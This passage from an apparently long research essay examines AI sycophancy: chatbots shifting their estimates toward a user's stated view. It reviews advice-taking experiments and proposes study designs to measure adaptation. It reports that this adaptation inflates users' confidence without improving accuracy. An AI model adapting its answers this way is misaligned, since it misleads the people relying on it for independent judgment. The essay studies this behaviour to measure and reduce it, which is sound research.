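Differences in comparison groups don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. Like Bo and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots, but they found no clear difference in accuracy, while Bo and colleagues found a large one.

Their tasks gave sycophancy less opportunity to do harm. A person leaning toward a higher tax estimate may be right, and a chatbot can support her with true statements about tax brackets. But a student who has misdiagnosed a problem in a program needs someone to reject the diagnosis, and can waste the whole session if the chatbot agrees. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to start with their own theories, because the two chatbots gave similar answers to open questions.

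The kind of sycophancy may matter too. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that MIT researchers are running experiments that separate numerical sycophancy, in which the AI moves its answer toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. Only numerical sycophancy corresponds to the adaptation rate s. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured which arguments the AI raised, and found that this predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

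The results for attitudes and choices are easier to reconcile. The more sycophantic chatbot did not push people's choices apart, but it made them surer of the side they had first leaned toward. On that measure, the gap between the two groups grew by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no AI. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes and certainty, the kind of outcome on which Conlon and Schwardmann also found an effect.

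These conversations were all short, lasting about three minutes in the 30 tasks, four in the donation experiment and up to 15 in the programming one. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no change in the effect over ten tasks, but each task raised a new question, so a misleading answer could not build on an earlier one. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but they studied how people approached their close relationships, not whether their decisions were correct. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when someone discusses the same decision with a chatbot for weeks.

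### Was the extra confidence earned?

People became more confident after talking to the ordinary chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, their certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their errors fell by 0.12, so some of the extra confidence was deserved. The two numbers measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that all of it was deserved.

Suppose that without AI, people are 60 percent sure that their answer is close to the correct one, and it is close 40 percent of the time. With AI, they become 65 percent sure. If their answer is now close 45 percent of the time, their accuracy has risen as much as their confidence, and they are as overconfident as before. If it is close only 41 percent of the time, their overconfidence has grown from 20 to 24 percentage points. Their average error could fall by the same amount in either case.

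The data could distinguish these cases. After each decision, participants said how certain they were that the best answer lay within a set distance of their own. For the seven tasks with a correct answer, the researchers could compare that certainty with how often the correct answer fell within that distance. The paper reports only changes in standard deviations, which can't show whether calibration improved.

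The more sycophantic chatbot gives more reason for doubt. On the tasks with a correct answer, it raised certainty by 0.17 standard deviations, but in the same statistical model accuracy improved by only 0.04, which could be zero. On the other tasks, it raised certainty by 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary chatbot. People gained this certainty from less information, since the sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts and raised a smaller share of opposing arguments.

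Confidence did not change significantly in the donation experiment, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. Average confidence was 82.7 with AI advice and 78.7 without it, a difference of roughly 0.19 standard deviations. That is at least as large as the increases with the ordinary chatbot in the larger experiment. Since a donation has no correct amount, nobody can check whether that confidence was justified.

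## Who should give an estimate first, the person or the AI?

The simplest way to keep an AI from moving its estimate toward the user's would be to have it answer before she states a view. But she then has the AI's number in mind when she makes her own estimate, and may never find out what she would have thought without it. If she works out her own answer first and includes it in the question, she forms her estimate without the AI's influence, but the AI can then move its estimate toward hers.

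People have the same problem with human advisers. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that people asking for an estimate included their own 20 to 50 percent of the time. For example, someone might ask how long a project will take and add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" (OBHDP newsletter, 2024). People did this more when they wanted to look capable and hardworking, and it improved the impression they made. But it made their final estimates less accurate, because averaging their own estimate with the adviser's helps less when the two share the same errors.

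Thinking about a decision before asking for advice can make this worse. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report two preregistered studies with 2,109 people. The more people had engaged with a decision before asking for advice, the more likely they were to tell the adviser their view. Few people need to impress a chatbot, but they are probably just as likely to inadvertently include a conclusion they have just reached in a prompt.

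### Is it better to have no opinion?

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared judges who formed a view before getting advice with judges who did not. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, points out that the advisers could not react to the judge. The order could therefore affect only the judge's side. According to Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, the judges were most confident when their advisers agreed, as Sniezek and Buckley had expected, and much less confident when all the advisers disagreed.

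Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, kept some judges from forming an opinion of their own. In their first experiment, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. About half saw the food's name, gave their own estimate, and then saw five estimates from earlier participants. The others saw a letter in place of the name and had to rely on six earlier estimates alone.

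The students who knew what food they were judging were off by 91.2 calories at first and by 76.2 after advice. Those who didn't know were off by only 66.0. They weighed the six numbers fairly evenly, while the students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5 percent of the time. The students who didn't know the food were more accurate but less confident. They put the chance that an estimate was within 15 percent of the truth at 47 percent, compared with 56 percent for the others.

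A second experiment, with 89 participants, skipped the first estimate. Those who knew the food's name were still less accurate, with errors of 76.0 calories compared with 66.1 for those who didn't. This knowledge was apparently enough for people to form an opinion and favor the advice that fit it. Woo (2025) also notes in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* that egocentric discounting shrinks but doesn't disappear when researchers skip the first estimate. Designers of AI tools therefore shouldn't assume that users have no opinion just because the tool didn't ask for one.

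The third experiment is closer to something people could do in practice. Participants estimated a food's calories from five pieces of advice, then learned the food's name and could revise their estimate. Their error was 63.9 calories before they knew the name and 66.2 afterward, compared with 78.2 for people who knew it from the start. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44 to 60 percent without making them more accurate.

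These results are hard to apply to someone with one chatbot. A judge who has no opinion and only one adviser can do little except copy, and a single estimate in the first experiment was off by 91.2 calories on average, as much as the students' own first guesses. Averaging two estimates reduced the error to 74.1 calories. If her only adviser is as accurate as she is, the judge needs her own estimate to average with the adviser's.

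Experiments with one piece of advice do favor forming an opinion first. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) asked people to guess a person's age from a photograph. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one experiment in which half of the 605 participants saw the advice before the photograph. The advice was fairly good because it was the median guess of another group, but people who saw it first trusted it less and tended to adjust away from it.

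In another experiment, with 1,232 participants, some of the advice was far too high or low, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw this advice first stayed too close to it. Overall, those who guessed before seeing advice were more accurate, although advice in either order was better than none.

The number of advisers probably explains much of the difference from the calorie experiments. Someone who sees the estimates 50, 84, 90, 120, 140 and 320 can tell that 320 is out of line, but if she saw only 320, she would need an idea of her own to compare it with.

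### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

Ending up close to an AI's answer can be reasonable. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, explains that anchoring can be a bias when people start from a weak anchor or adjust too little. The important question is whether people also follow the AI when it is wrong.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them. The AI did not receive the provisional answers, so it could not adapt to them.

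When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered first. To see whether this helped, the researchers looked at findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right about these, the radiologists who saw its output from the start were right 96 percent of the time and the others 94 percent. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 percent.

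Answering first therefore made the radiologists rely less on the AI, whether or not it was right. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that radiologists do better seeing the AI's output immediately if the AI is right more than about two thirds of the time. That threshold is very rough, because it depends on small differences between two small groups.

Over all findings, accuracy was 91 percent when participants saw the AI's output from the start and 90 percent when they gave a provisional answer first. The AI alone scored 94 percent. But only 7 percent of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93 percent. Overall accuracy is therefore too coarse to show which order is better here.

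The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI's advice. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, equal to about 5 percent of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording provisional answers did not detectably slow them down.

Reopening a finished assessment takes effort, which may be one reason for the few revisions. People may also interpret new evidence in light of their first leaning. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment by Carlson and Russo in which 248 students read about mock trials. The students' early leanings biased how they viewed later evidence, even though they had all watched a video telling them not to reach hasty conclusions.

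Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with laypeople, which had mixed results. In one, recording a prediction before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved accuracy. In another it made no difference, and in a third it reduced people's reliance on wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues' trial can't settle the question either, because when physicians answered first, the AI could read their answers. Any disadvantage of answering first could come from physicians sticking to their diagnoses, the AI repeating those diagnoses, or both.

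### Four ways to order the estimates

In the coin-jar example, the judge would guess 100 on her own and the AI's private estimate is 60. As before, she gives advice a weight of 0.39, and the AI moves its estimate halfway toward any estimate it receives.

When the person estimates first and includes her estimate of 100 in her question, the AI answers 80 and she ends at 92.2. This protects her from a bad AI, since little of its private estimate reaches her, but it loses most of what a good AI could add. The physicians who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial worked this way.

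The person can estimate first and hide her estimate from the AI. Suppose she writes down 100 where the AI can't read it, asks an open question, gets the answer 60, and settles on 84.4. Her first estimate and the AI's are independent, but she may barely change hers after seeing the AI's, like the radiologists who gave provisional answers. The AI must also never receive her number, because in Everett and colleagues' trial, telling the AI to do its own analysis first was not enough to keep its estimate independent.

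**If the AI goes first**, it gives its estimate of 60 coins before she has made hers. It can't adapt to her, but she may adapt to it. If a is the weight she gives the AI's number, her estimate is (1 − a)J + aP. With a = 0.7, that is 72 coins, which is 12 coins from the AI's estimate instead of 40. The small gap doesn't confirm her estimate, because her estimate is already partly based on the AI's. Rader and colleagues tested this order with advice from people, and Everett and colleagues tested it with an AI. The radiologists who saw the X-ray and the AI's output together were in a similar position.

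**Both can estimate separately and then compare.** She writes down 100, the AI estimates 60 without seeing her number, and a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the midpoint, combines the two into 80. The rule keeps her from giving her own estimate too much weight, but it can't allow for a difference in ability that she didn't anticipate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's data support such a rule for human advice. The average of each student's first estimate and the five pieces of advice was off by 55.2 calories, compared with 76.2 for the students' final estimates. If she asks the AI to compare the estimates, it will see her number and may adapt to it. It is safer to calculate the midpoint before discussing why the estimates differ.

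The best order depends on how accurate the AI is. The table shows the judge's typical error, assuming that her own estimates have a typical error of 10 coins and that the two private estimates have independent errors. The weight of 0.7 for hearing the AI first is an assumption meant to represent strong anchoring.

| Arrangement | AI's private error 5 | AI's private error 10 | AI's private error 20 |
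|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Person first, estimate shown | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Person first, estimate hidden | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| AI first | 4.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Both separately, then the midpoint | 5.6 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

Hearing the AI first gives the best result with the most accurate AI and the worst with the least accurate one. Showing the AI the estimate gives a similar error however good the AI is, and is the best option with a poor AI because adaptation protects the judge from bad advice. Someone who doesn't know how good the AI is would do reasonably well to hide her estimate from it, which beats having no advice in all three columns. But that depends on her using the advice. If she moved only 5 percent of the way toward it, her error would be about 9.5 coins in every column.

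### Sharing the facts without the conclusion

Someone who hides her estimate may also leave out facts the AI needs. Suppose a manager thinks a project will take eight weeks and knows that two of her five engineers will be away for the first month. If she asks only how long such a project takes, the AI can't allow for the absences. She can mention the absences without giving her eight-week estimate.

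*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) considers people who have information that a model lacks. It recommends a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which the person relies completely on the model for the information it has already used and concentrates on the rest. A chatbot user can often type in the missing information instead.

If she shares her facts with the AI, she has to give its answer more weight, or sharing them may gain her very little. Suppose she and the AI start with independent errors of 10 coins each. A fact she shares halves the AI's error to 5, but both now rely on the same fact, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If she still gives the advice a weight of 0.39, her typical error is 7.3 coins, compared with 7.2 before she shared anything. If she adopts the AI's answer, her error is 5.0. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found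 that people often fail to adjust the weight in this way.

The facts a person chooses to share can also reveal the conclusion they favor. A manager who hopes for eight weeks may mention the experienced team and forget the supplier who always delivers late. The AI's advice would then lean toward her view even if she never gave her number. Leaving assumptions out of a prompt is harder than it sounds. Koyuturk and colleagues trained users to do it, but the training did not reduce the share of users' mistakes that reappeared in the advice. It may help to list the facts before reaching a conclusion, or to have a colleague who disagrees look for missing facts.

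Some knowledge is hard to state as facts. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and her judgment is evidence the AI can't get any other way. She can write down her own estimate of the risk, ask the AI for one based on the measurements, and combine the two afterward, so that her impression counts only once in the decision.

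## What experiments could measure an adviser that adapts to the judge?

Most of the losses in the coin jar example are calculated. To observe them in people, an experimenter needs the adviser's private estimate, P, which ordinary advice experiments have no reason to record. P is hard to get from a human adviser, because someone who has heard "100 coins" can't reliably say what they would have thought otherwise. But an AI system can answer the same question in two separate conversations, one that mentions "100 coins" and one that doesn't, so neither answer affects the other.

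### Blind and informed queries

In a blind query, the researcher sends the AI the photograph and the question. In an informed query, she adds one sentence giving the judge's estimate and changes nothing else. The adaptation rate is then

s = (informed advice − blind advice) / (J − blind advice)

One pair of queries isn't enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and this noise makes the rate look too high. Suppose an AI ignores the judge completely and its answers scatter around 60. If the blind answer happens to be 52, the informed one will probably be nearer 60, which looks like a step toward the judge's 100. A researcher who fits a single rate to many such pairs will on average get

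(sD² + v) / (D² + v)

where D² is the average squared gap between J and P, and v is the variance of the error in the blind answer. With D² = 200 and answers that scatter by 5 coins (v = 25), an AI that doesn't adapt at all appears to have a rate of 0.11. Averaging 50 blind answers reduces v to 0.5 and the false rate to 0.002. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a study of how people answer questions with chatbots, used 50 separate answers per question to establish how well each model did alone.

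Jhang sent each query as a new call with no memory of the others, in shuffled order, and included a version of each question that mentioned no number. The questions must be hard enough that the AI is unsure, because otherwise its answer is unlikely to shift. A third query that attributes the estimate to someone else, as Atwell and colleagues did with opinions, would show how much of the shift depends on the number being the user's.

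### From the private estimate to the final one

To find the effective weight, the researcher regresses F − J (how far the judge moved) on P − J (how far the private estimate was from J). This means fitting the straight line through zero that best predicts the first quantity from the second. The slope is the effective weight, w(1 − s). Regressing F − J on A − J instead gives w.

A single regression can't include both A − J and P − J if every adviser adapts at the same rate, because A − J is then always the same fraction of P − J. An experiment therefore needs advisers with several adaptation rates. Liu and Sinchaisri point out a similar problem with two advisers whose distances from the participant's forecast rise and fall together.

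People also don't give quite the same answer twice, even without advice. Someone whose first estimate was unusually high will tend to give a lower one the second time, which looks like movement toward P if P was also lower. If the first estimates contain a passing error of 4 coins that the second ones don't share, the slope will be 16/200, or 0.08, for people who never saw any advice. One group should therefore estimate twice without advice. Running the same regression on their answers, with a P they never saw, measures this false effect.

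### Problems with the usual ratio

The usual measure of weight of advice, (F − J)/(A − J), works poorly for an adaptive adviser because adaptation shrinks the denominator. If the judge's first estimate (J) is 100 and the advice (A) is 102, a final estimate (F) of 105 gives a weight of 2.5 and a final estimate of 99 gives −0.5, and we learn little about the judge from either weight.

How researchers treat such cases can decide the result. In *Seeking advice*, distant advice got more weight than close advice when the researchers excluded outliers, but the effect reversed in two of the three experiments when they excluded nothing. Liu and Sinchaisri's average weights, by contrast, hardly changed when they raised the minimum gap from one unit to ten, and only 3 of their 414 rounds with a single adviser had a gap of less than five units.

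Small gaps are common with an adaptive adviser, so excluding them removes many trials. If judge and adviser have independent errors of 10 coins each, dropping every trial with a gap under five coins removes 28 percent of trials at s = 0 and 84 percent at s = 0.75. The trials left at s = 0.75 would be those in which judge and adviser disagreed most before the adviser adapted, so they would not be comparable with the trials left at s = 0.

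Regression avoids the exclusions. Its slope is

Σ(A − J)(F − J) / Σ(A − J)²

which is the average of the individual ratios, each weighted by its squared gap. A ratio from a gap of 2 coins counts a hundredth as much as one from a gap of 20.

Regression alone doesn't account for the clustering of weights at 0 and 1. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) proposed a "dual hurdle" model in which the judge first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. Only a judge who compromises then chooses a weight between 0 and 1. If 40 percent of judges decline, 10 percent adopt and the other half compromise at an average weight of 0.58, the mean weight is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.39.

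Separating the stages can change how we interpret older results. In Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis, the extra weight that people gave algorithms in Logg and colleagues' experiments came from the first decision, not from how far people moved once they compromised. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

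The model allows no weights above 1, so it needs one change for an adaptive adviser. A judge who fully corrects for strong adaptation has to move past the advice, which gives her a weight above 1. Researchers usually trim such weights to 1, but that would record her as having simply copied the advice. It is better to apply the model to (F − J)/(P − J), because its denominator doesn't shrink as the adviser adapts. On this measure, a judge who declines the advice scores 0, one who copies it scores 1 − s, and one who moves all the way to the private estimate scores 1.

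Weights also differ between people and between questions. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, replace the ratio with a regression that estimates these differences directly. In the form given by Rebholz (2023), and with k for the weight,

F = kA + (1 − k)J + error

where k is an overall average plus an adjustment for the person and another for the question. The method treats the first estimate and the advice as outside inputs to the final judgment. Adapted advice isn't an outside input, since it partly consists of J, so P should take the place of A. The average k is then the effective weight. According to Rebholz, Biella and Hütter, in *Reassessing selected wisdom of crowds findings by process-consistent statistical modeling*, the approach also works where people never make an independent first estimate, so researchers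 could use it for users who consult the AI before forming a view.

### Intervals and bets

None of these weights shows when a judge keeps her number but becomes surer of it. Soll and colleagues measured how the whole range of probabilities changes. A quicker method is to ask the judge for a 90 percent interval before and after the advice, then count how often the interval contains the true number.

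People need a reason to report honest intervals. One standard scoring rule gives them penalty points equal to the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. They do best by stating the range they believe has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. If the jar holds 75 coins, the interval 90 to 110 gets 20 + 20 × 15 = 320 penalty points, and the interval 70 to 120 gets 50.

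Bets are easier to explain. The participant chooses between a prize if the truth lies within ten coins of her estimate and a stated chance, such as 70 percent, of winning the same prize. The researcher varies the stated chance to find where the participant switches from one option to the other. That chance is her confidence that her estimate is within ten coins of the truth. Bets measure one probability at a time, so they take more questions than intervals do.

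### A proposed experiment

The experiment could use thirty photographs of jars, provided a pilot study confirmed that people and the AI are about equally accurate on them and don't make all the same mistakes. Before the experiment, the researchers collect 50 blind answers from the AI for each photograph. Each participant gets one of the 50 at random as the private estimate, P. Because different people get different private estimates for the same jar, the researchers can separate the influence of the estimate from that of the photograph.

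The participant enters an estimate and a 90 percent interval. Software computes the advice, A = (1 − s)P + sJ, rounds it to a whole number and displays it, and the participant can then revise both answers. *Seeking advice* similarly calculated advice from the participant's own number and the true value, and added random noise of up to 8 calories to hide the pattern. But its advice generally pointed toward the truth, so it was not based on an adviser's private estimate.

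Each participant keeps the same adaptation rate throughout, which gives her a chance to notice it. The researchers assign people at random to 15 groups:

| Number of groups | Adaptation rate | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Each rate either disclosed or not |
| 2 | 0 and 0.5 | Three rounds of advice on each jar |
| 2 | 0 and 0.5 | True count shown after each jar |
| 2 | 0.5 | Advice adapted to another participant's estimate, with or without the true count |
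| 1 | No advice | Two estimates of each jar |

Except where noted in the table, participants get one round of advice, no disclosure and no true counts. When there is disclosure, participants at s = 0.5 read that the AI moved its own answer halfway toward theirs, and participants at s = 0 read that it did not see their estimate.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a disclosed advising policy can itself change how much advice people accept. In this preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions, some people used an AI that always gave advice, and others used one they knew sometimes withheld it. The researchers kept the quality of the advice the same and never told anyone who had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the selective AI, while those who didn't tended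 to accept less. Self-rated experts also accepted less advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. A study of adaptation should therefore ask people how good they think they are at the task, and compare any change in acceptance over 30 jars with the change in the group whose adviser doesn't adapt.

### Separating closeness from copying

Adaptation brings the advice closer to the judge's own estimate and also incorporates that estimate into it. Wanzel and colleagues separated closeness from agreement among several advisers, but with one adviser the useful comparison is between adapted advice and independent advice that happens to be equally close.

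Suppose two judges each guess 100 coins and then see advice of 80. The first judge's adviser really thinks the answer is 80, while the second judge's adviser thinks it is 60 but has moved halfway toward the judge's guess. The judges see identical screens, so on average they should react the same way, perhaps by settling on 90. If the judge's guess and the adviser's private estimate have independent errors of typically 10 coins, the best final estimate is their average, which is 90 in the first case and 80 in the second. A final estimate of 90 has a typical error of 7.1 coins in the first case and 12.2 in the second.

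The honest cases come from the group with s = 0, where some private estimates are close to the judge's by chance. The researchers can match these trials to adapted ones with the same photograph and the same gap. They shouldn't search a pool for an estimate close to the judge's, because that would recreate the selected advice of Yaniv and colleagues' calorie experiment. If confidence is the same in the matched trials but accuracy is lower in the adapted ones, the difference is overconfidence that adaptation caused.

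The second control uses advice that has moved toward a different participant's estimate of the same jar. This advice is as accurate as advice adapted to the judge, with a typical error of 7.1 coins, but it doesn't contain her mistake. If she gives it a weight of 0.39, her typical error falls to 6.7, compared with 8.3 when the adviser has moved toward her. The calculation treats the two participants' errors as independent. People often misjudge the same jar in the same direction, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

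### What different users would do

Conlon and Schwardmann's model of users who correct for sycophancy suggests one extreme, a user who knows the rate of sycophancy, s, and corrects for it fully. She raises her weight on the advice from w to w/(1 − s), so a weight of 0.39 becomes 0.78 at s = 0.5 and 1.56 at s = 0.75. Her effective weight stays at 0.39, her typical error stays at 7.2 coins, and her 90 percent intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

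A user who doesn't notice keeps her weight at 0.39 whatever the rate. If she also judges everyone's accuracy by the gap she sees, her intervals become much too narrow:

| Adaptation rate s | Weight after full correction | Effective weight if unnoticed | Typical error if unnoticed | How often her 90% interval is right if unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 7.2 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 7.7 | 76% |
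| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 8.3 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 26% |

Many people will probably correct only partly. If a user believes that the rate is r, her weight becomes w/(1 − r), so someone who suspects a rate of 0.25 when the true rate is 0.5 has a weight of 0.52. An average weight of 0.58 could come from a group in which most people correct partly, or from one in which half correct fully, half don't notice, and nobody has a weight near 0.58. Estimating each person's weight separately distinguishes the two cases.

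Researchers could also end the session by showing each participant a few of her own trials and asking what the AI would have said without seeing her estimate. If she guessed 100 and the AI said 80, answering 80 means she assumed the AI didn't adapt, while answering 60 means she had worked out that it moves halfway toward her estimate.

Disclosure could also make people less accurate. People who learn that the AI moves toward them may ignore its advice, and at a weight of 0 their typical error is 10 coins. At s = 0.5, the error is 8.3 for people who never noticed, because they still get some benefit from the adviser.

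Showing people the true counts should improve their calibration, because they can see how far off they are. It may do less to correct the weight they give the advice. At s = 0.5, people who learn how accurate the advice is but assume its errors are independent of their own will give it a weight of about 0.67. The correct weight is 1, so this result is easy to mistake for partial correction. For advice adapted to someone else, 0.67 is correct. If people end up near 0.67 whether the advice was adapted to them or to someone else, they have learned how accurate it is but missed that the advice adapted to them contains their own estimate.

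The two kinds of user are easiest to tell apart over three rounds on the same jar. In the coin-jar example with s = 0.5, a user who doesn't notice the adaptation keeps moving toward the adviser's 60 and reaches 80.9 after three rounds. A user who fully corrects for it goes to 84.4 in the first round and stays there, because the later answers contain nothing new.

### How many participants?

A rough estimate of the sample size assumes that people's weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and that final estimates scatter by 6 coins around what each person's weight predicts. The study then needs about 15 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting full correction at s = 0.5, by comparing w with its value at s = 0. If people assume half the true rate, it needs about 130 per group, and if they assume a quarter of it, about 700. At 130 per group, the whole experiment would take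 1,950 participants.

This formula doesn't account for the pile-up at 0 and 1 or for everyone seeing the same 30 jars. A simulation can account for both. A computer creates artificial participants, some of whom always decline, some of whom copy, and some of whom correct for part of the adaptation. It generates their answers, runs the planned analysis, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The share of runs that detect the effect is the study's power, and the researchers add participants until that share is high enough. Riedl and Weidmann checked one of their null results this way. They found at least an 80 percent chance of detecting person-specific effects of question difficulty if the variance of those effects exceeded 16 percent of the variance in people's general gain from AI.

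Simulation also requires researchers to write the analysis before they have data and to decide the smallest effect that would matter. Jhang fixed both in advance for 45 tests on language models. Eleven tests confirmed the predicted direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum he had set.

### An adviser that responds to another AI

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment comes closest to testing an adviser that adapts on purpose, though its adviser responded to a rival adviser and not to the participant. In five of the 32 rounds, the municipal system's forecast was as far from the true outcome as the personal assistant's, but on the opposite side. If the true outcome was 75 and the assistant's forecast was 95, the system's was 55. Nobody told the participants about this rule.

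Anyone who averaged the two numbers would have been exactly right. In the last four rounds, which allow the fairest comparison, participants' final forecasts were still off by 24.9 units with this counteracting advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants missed the truth partly because they kept using their own forecasts. In earlier rounds with both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.35 on the participant's own number, 0.37 on the municipal system's and 0.28 on the assistant's. In the example, someone who started at 100 would end at 0.35 × 100 + 0.37 × 55 + 0.28 × 95, or about 82. An advising rule that works perfectly in theory therefore has to be tested on people's final decisions. A real adviser also couldn't use this particular rule, because it requires knowing the right answer.

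In another part of the experiment, people had to type a code to see the assistant's advice. Over ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw it and three saw it every time. If people can choose whether to ask an adaptive AI, those who ask will differ from those who don't, so a first study should show everyone the advice.

### Scripted or live advisers

A formula gives the researcher exact control over s, but it produces only a number, which people may treat differently from a chatbot's reply. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used simple prediction programs to produce answers and GPT-4o to turn the main factors behind each answer into a short explanation. A language model could do the same for adapted estimates, but the researchers would have to check what it wrote. If the AI's own count from a photograph is 60 and its adapted estimate is 80, the photograph doesn't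 support the estimate, so the model may make up reasons that persuade people more than the number alone would.

A live chatbot is more realistic but harder to control. Its rate of adaptation varies with the question and the wording. The rate is probably highest on hard questions, where the chatbot's answers are least certain, so a researcher could blame adaptation for errors that the difficulty caused. Companies can also change a model during a study. Jhang could record which model he had requested, but he couldn't verify whether the provider had changed it or see all the hidden instructions that some of the models received.

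Random assignment solves the first problem. Every participant writes down an estimate and types a question. The software adds the estimate to the message for a random half of the questions. The chatbot, the people and the questions are otherwise the same, so any average difference in final accuracy comes from the AI having seen the estimate. Participants must leave their estimate out of the question itself, which the software can check. For each informed reply, the researchers also collect blind replies to the same question to calculate the adaptation rate.

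The formula is the better starting point because it shows how people respond to a known rate. The live version then shows which rates people encounter in practice.

### Incentives and deception

Participants should earn money for the first estimate as well as the final one. If only the final one counts, they can type anything at first and wait for the advice, so J no longer measures what they think. Liu and Sinchaisri based a quarter of the score on the first forecast and three quarters on the last. Paying for the first estimate also discourages people who know that the AI adapts from entering a false number to see how the advice changes.

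Higher pay probably won't remove overconfidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, AI advice raised confidence by about 46 points when the stakes were low and by about 36 when they were high. It reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both cases.

*Seeking advice* falsely told participants that the numbers came from 100 people in an earlier experiment, then corrected this afterward. An experiment on adaptation can mostly avoid false statements. Researchers can truthfully tell the undisclosed groups that an AI system helped produce the estimate, without saying whether it saw the participants' own estimates. This still withholds something important, so the researchers should explain the procedure at the end and let people withdraw their data. They could test confidence more cleanly by telling these groups that the AI worked independently, but this would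 mean lying to them about the procedure.

Online participants may also consult a chatbot of their own. Tsuchiya and Baba prohibited this. To detect it, a researcher could add a few jars with unusual true counts and check whether participants' first answers are suspiciously close to a popular model's.

### Questions without a number

Many decisions are choices between answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. For these, the adaptation rate is the chance that the AI switches to the user's answer when its own private answer differs.

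*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for AI advice that does not adapt, drawn from ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the advice contradicted people, they adopted it 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. Signal detection theory measures people's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to follow advice. By its standard formula, the two rates are only 0.43 standard deviations apart, so people could barely tell good advice from bad.

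If the AI gives way in half of all disagreements, people never see half of the corrections they need. As with numerical advice, they might still adopt 34 percent of the correct objections they see, but that is only 17 percent of those the AI would have made on its own.

Riedl and Weidmann show how to separate people's judgment from their deference to an AI adviser. They reanalyzed data from 1,621 people who had classified reviews or answered logic questions, either alone or with an AI's fixed answers. People with the AI were 6 to 25 percentage points more accurate when its answer was right and 11 to 14 points less accurate when it was wrong. In their model, judgment is the average of a person's log odds of answering correctly when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and deference is half the difference between those two log odds.

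A person's accuracy with one AI doesn't show how well they use advice. For example, one person is right 88 percent of the time when the AI is right and 50 percent when it is wrong, while another is right 77 and 69 percent of the time. Both have the same judgment score, but the first defers much more. With an AI that is right on 84 percent of questions, the first person gets 82 percent right and the second 76. With an AI that is right half the time, they get 69 and 73 percent right. For an adaptive adviser, the researcher should sort the questions by whether the adviser's private answer was right, because the answer it displays depends on the user.

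The number of questions also matters. On 20 logic questions, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But when Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, they could not rule out chance as the explanation for that advantage.

Their main dataset, on 667 people and two chatbots, may already contain evidence on adaptation. Some participants gave a provisional answer before they talked to the AI, and the data also include the conversations and the answers the chatbots gave on their own. A researcher could check whether the chatbots departed from their usual answer more often when the user had mentioned a different one.

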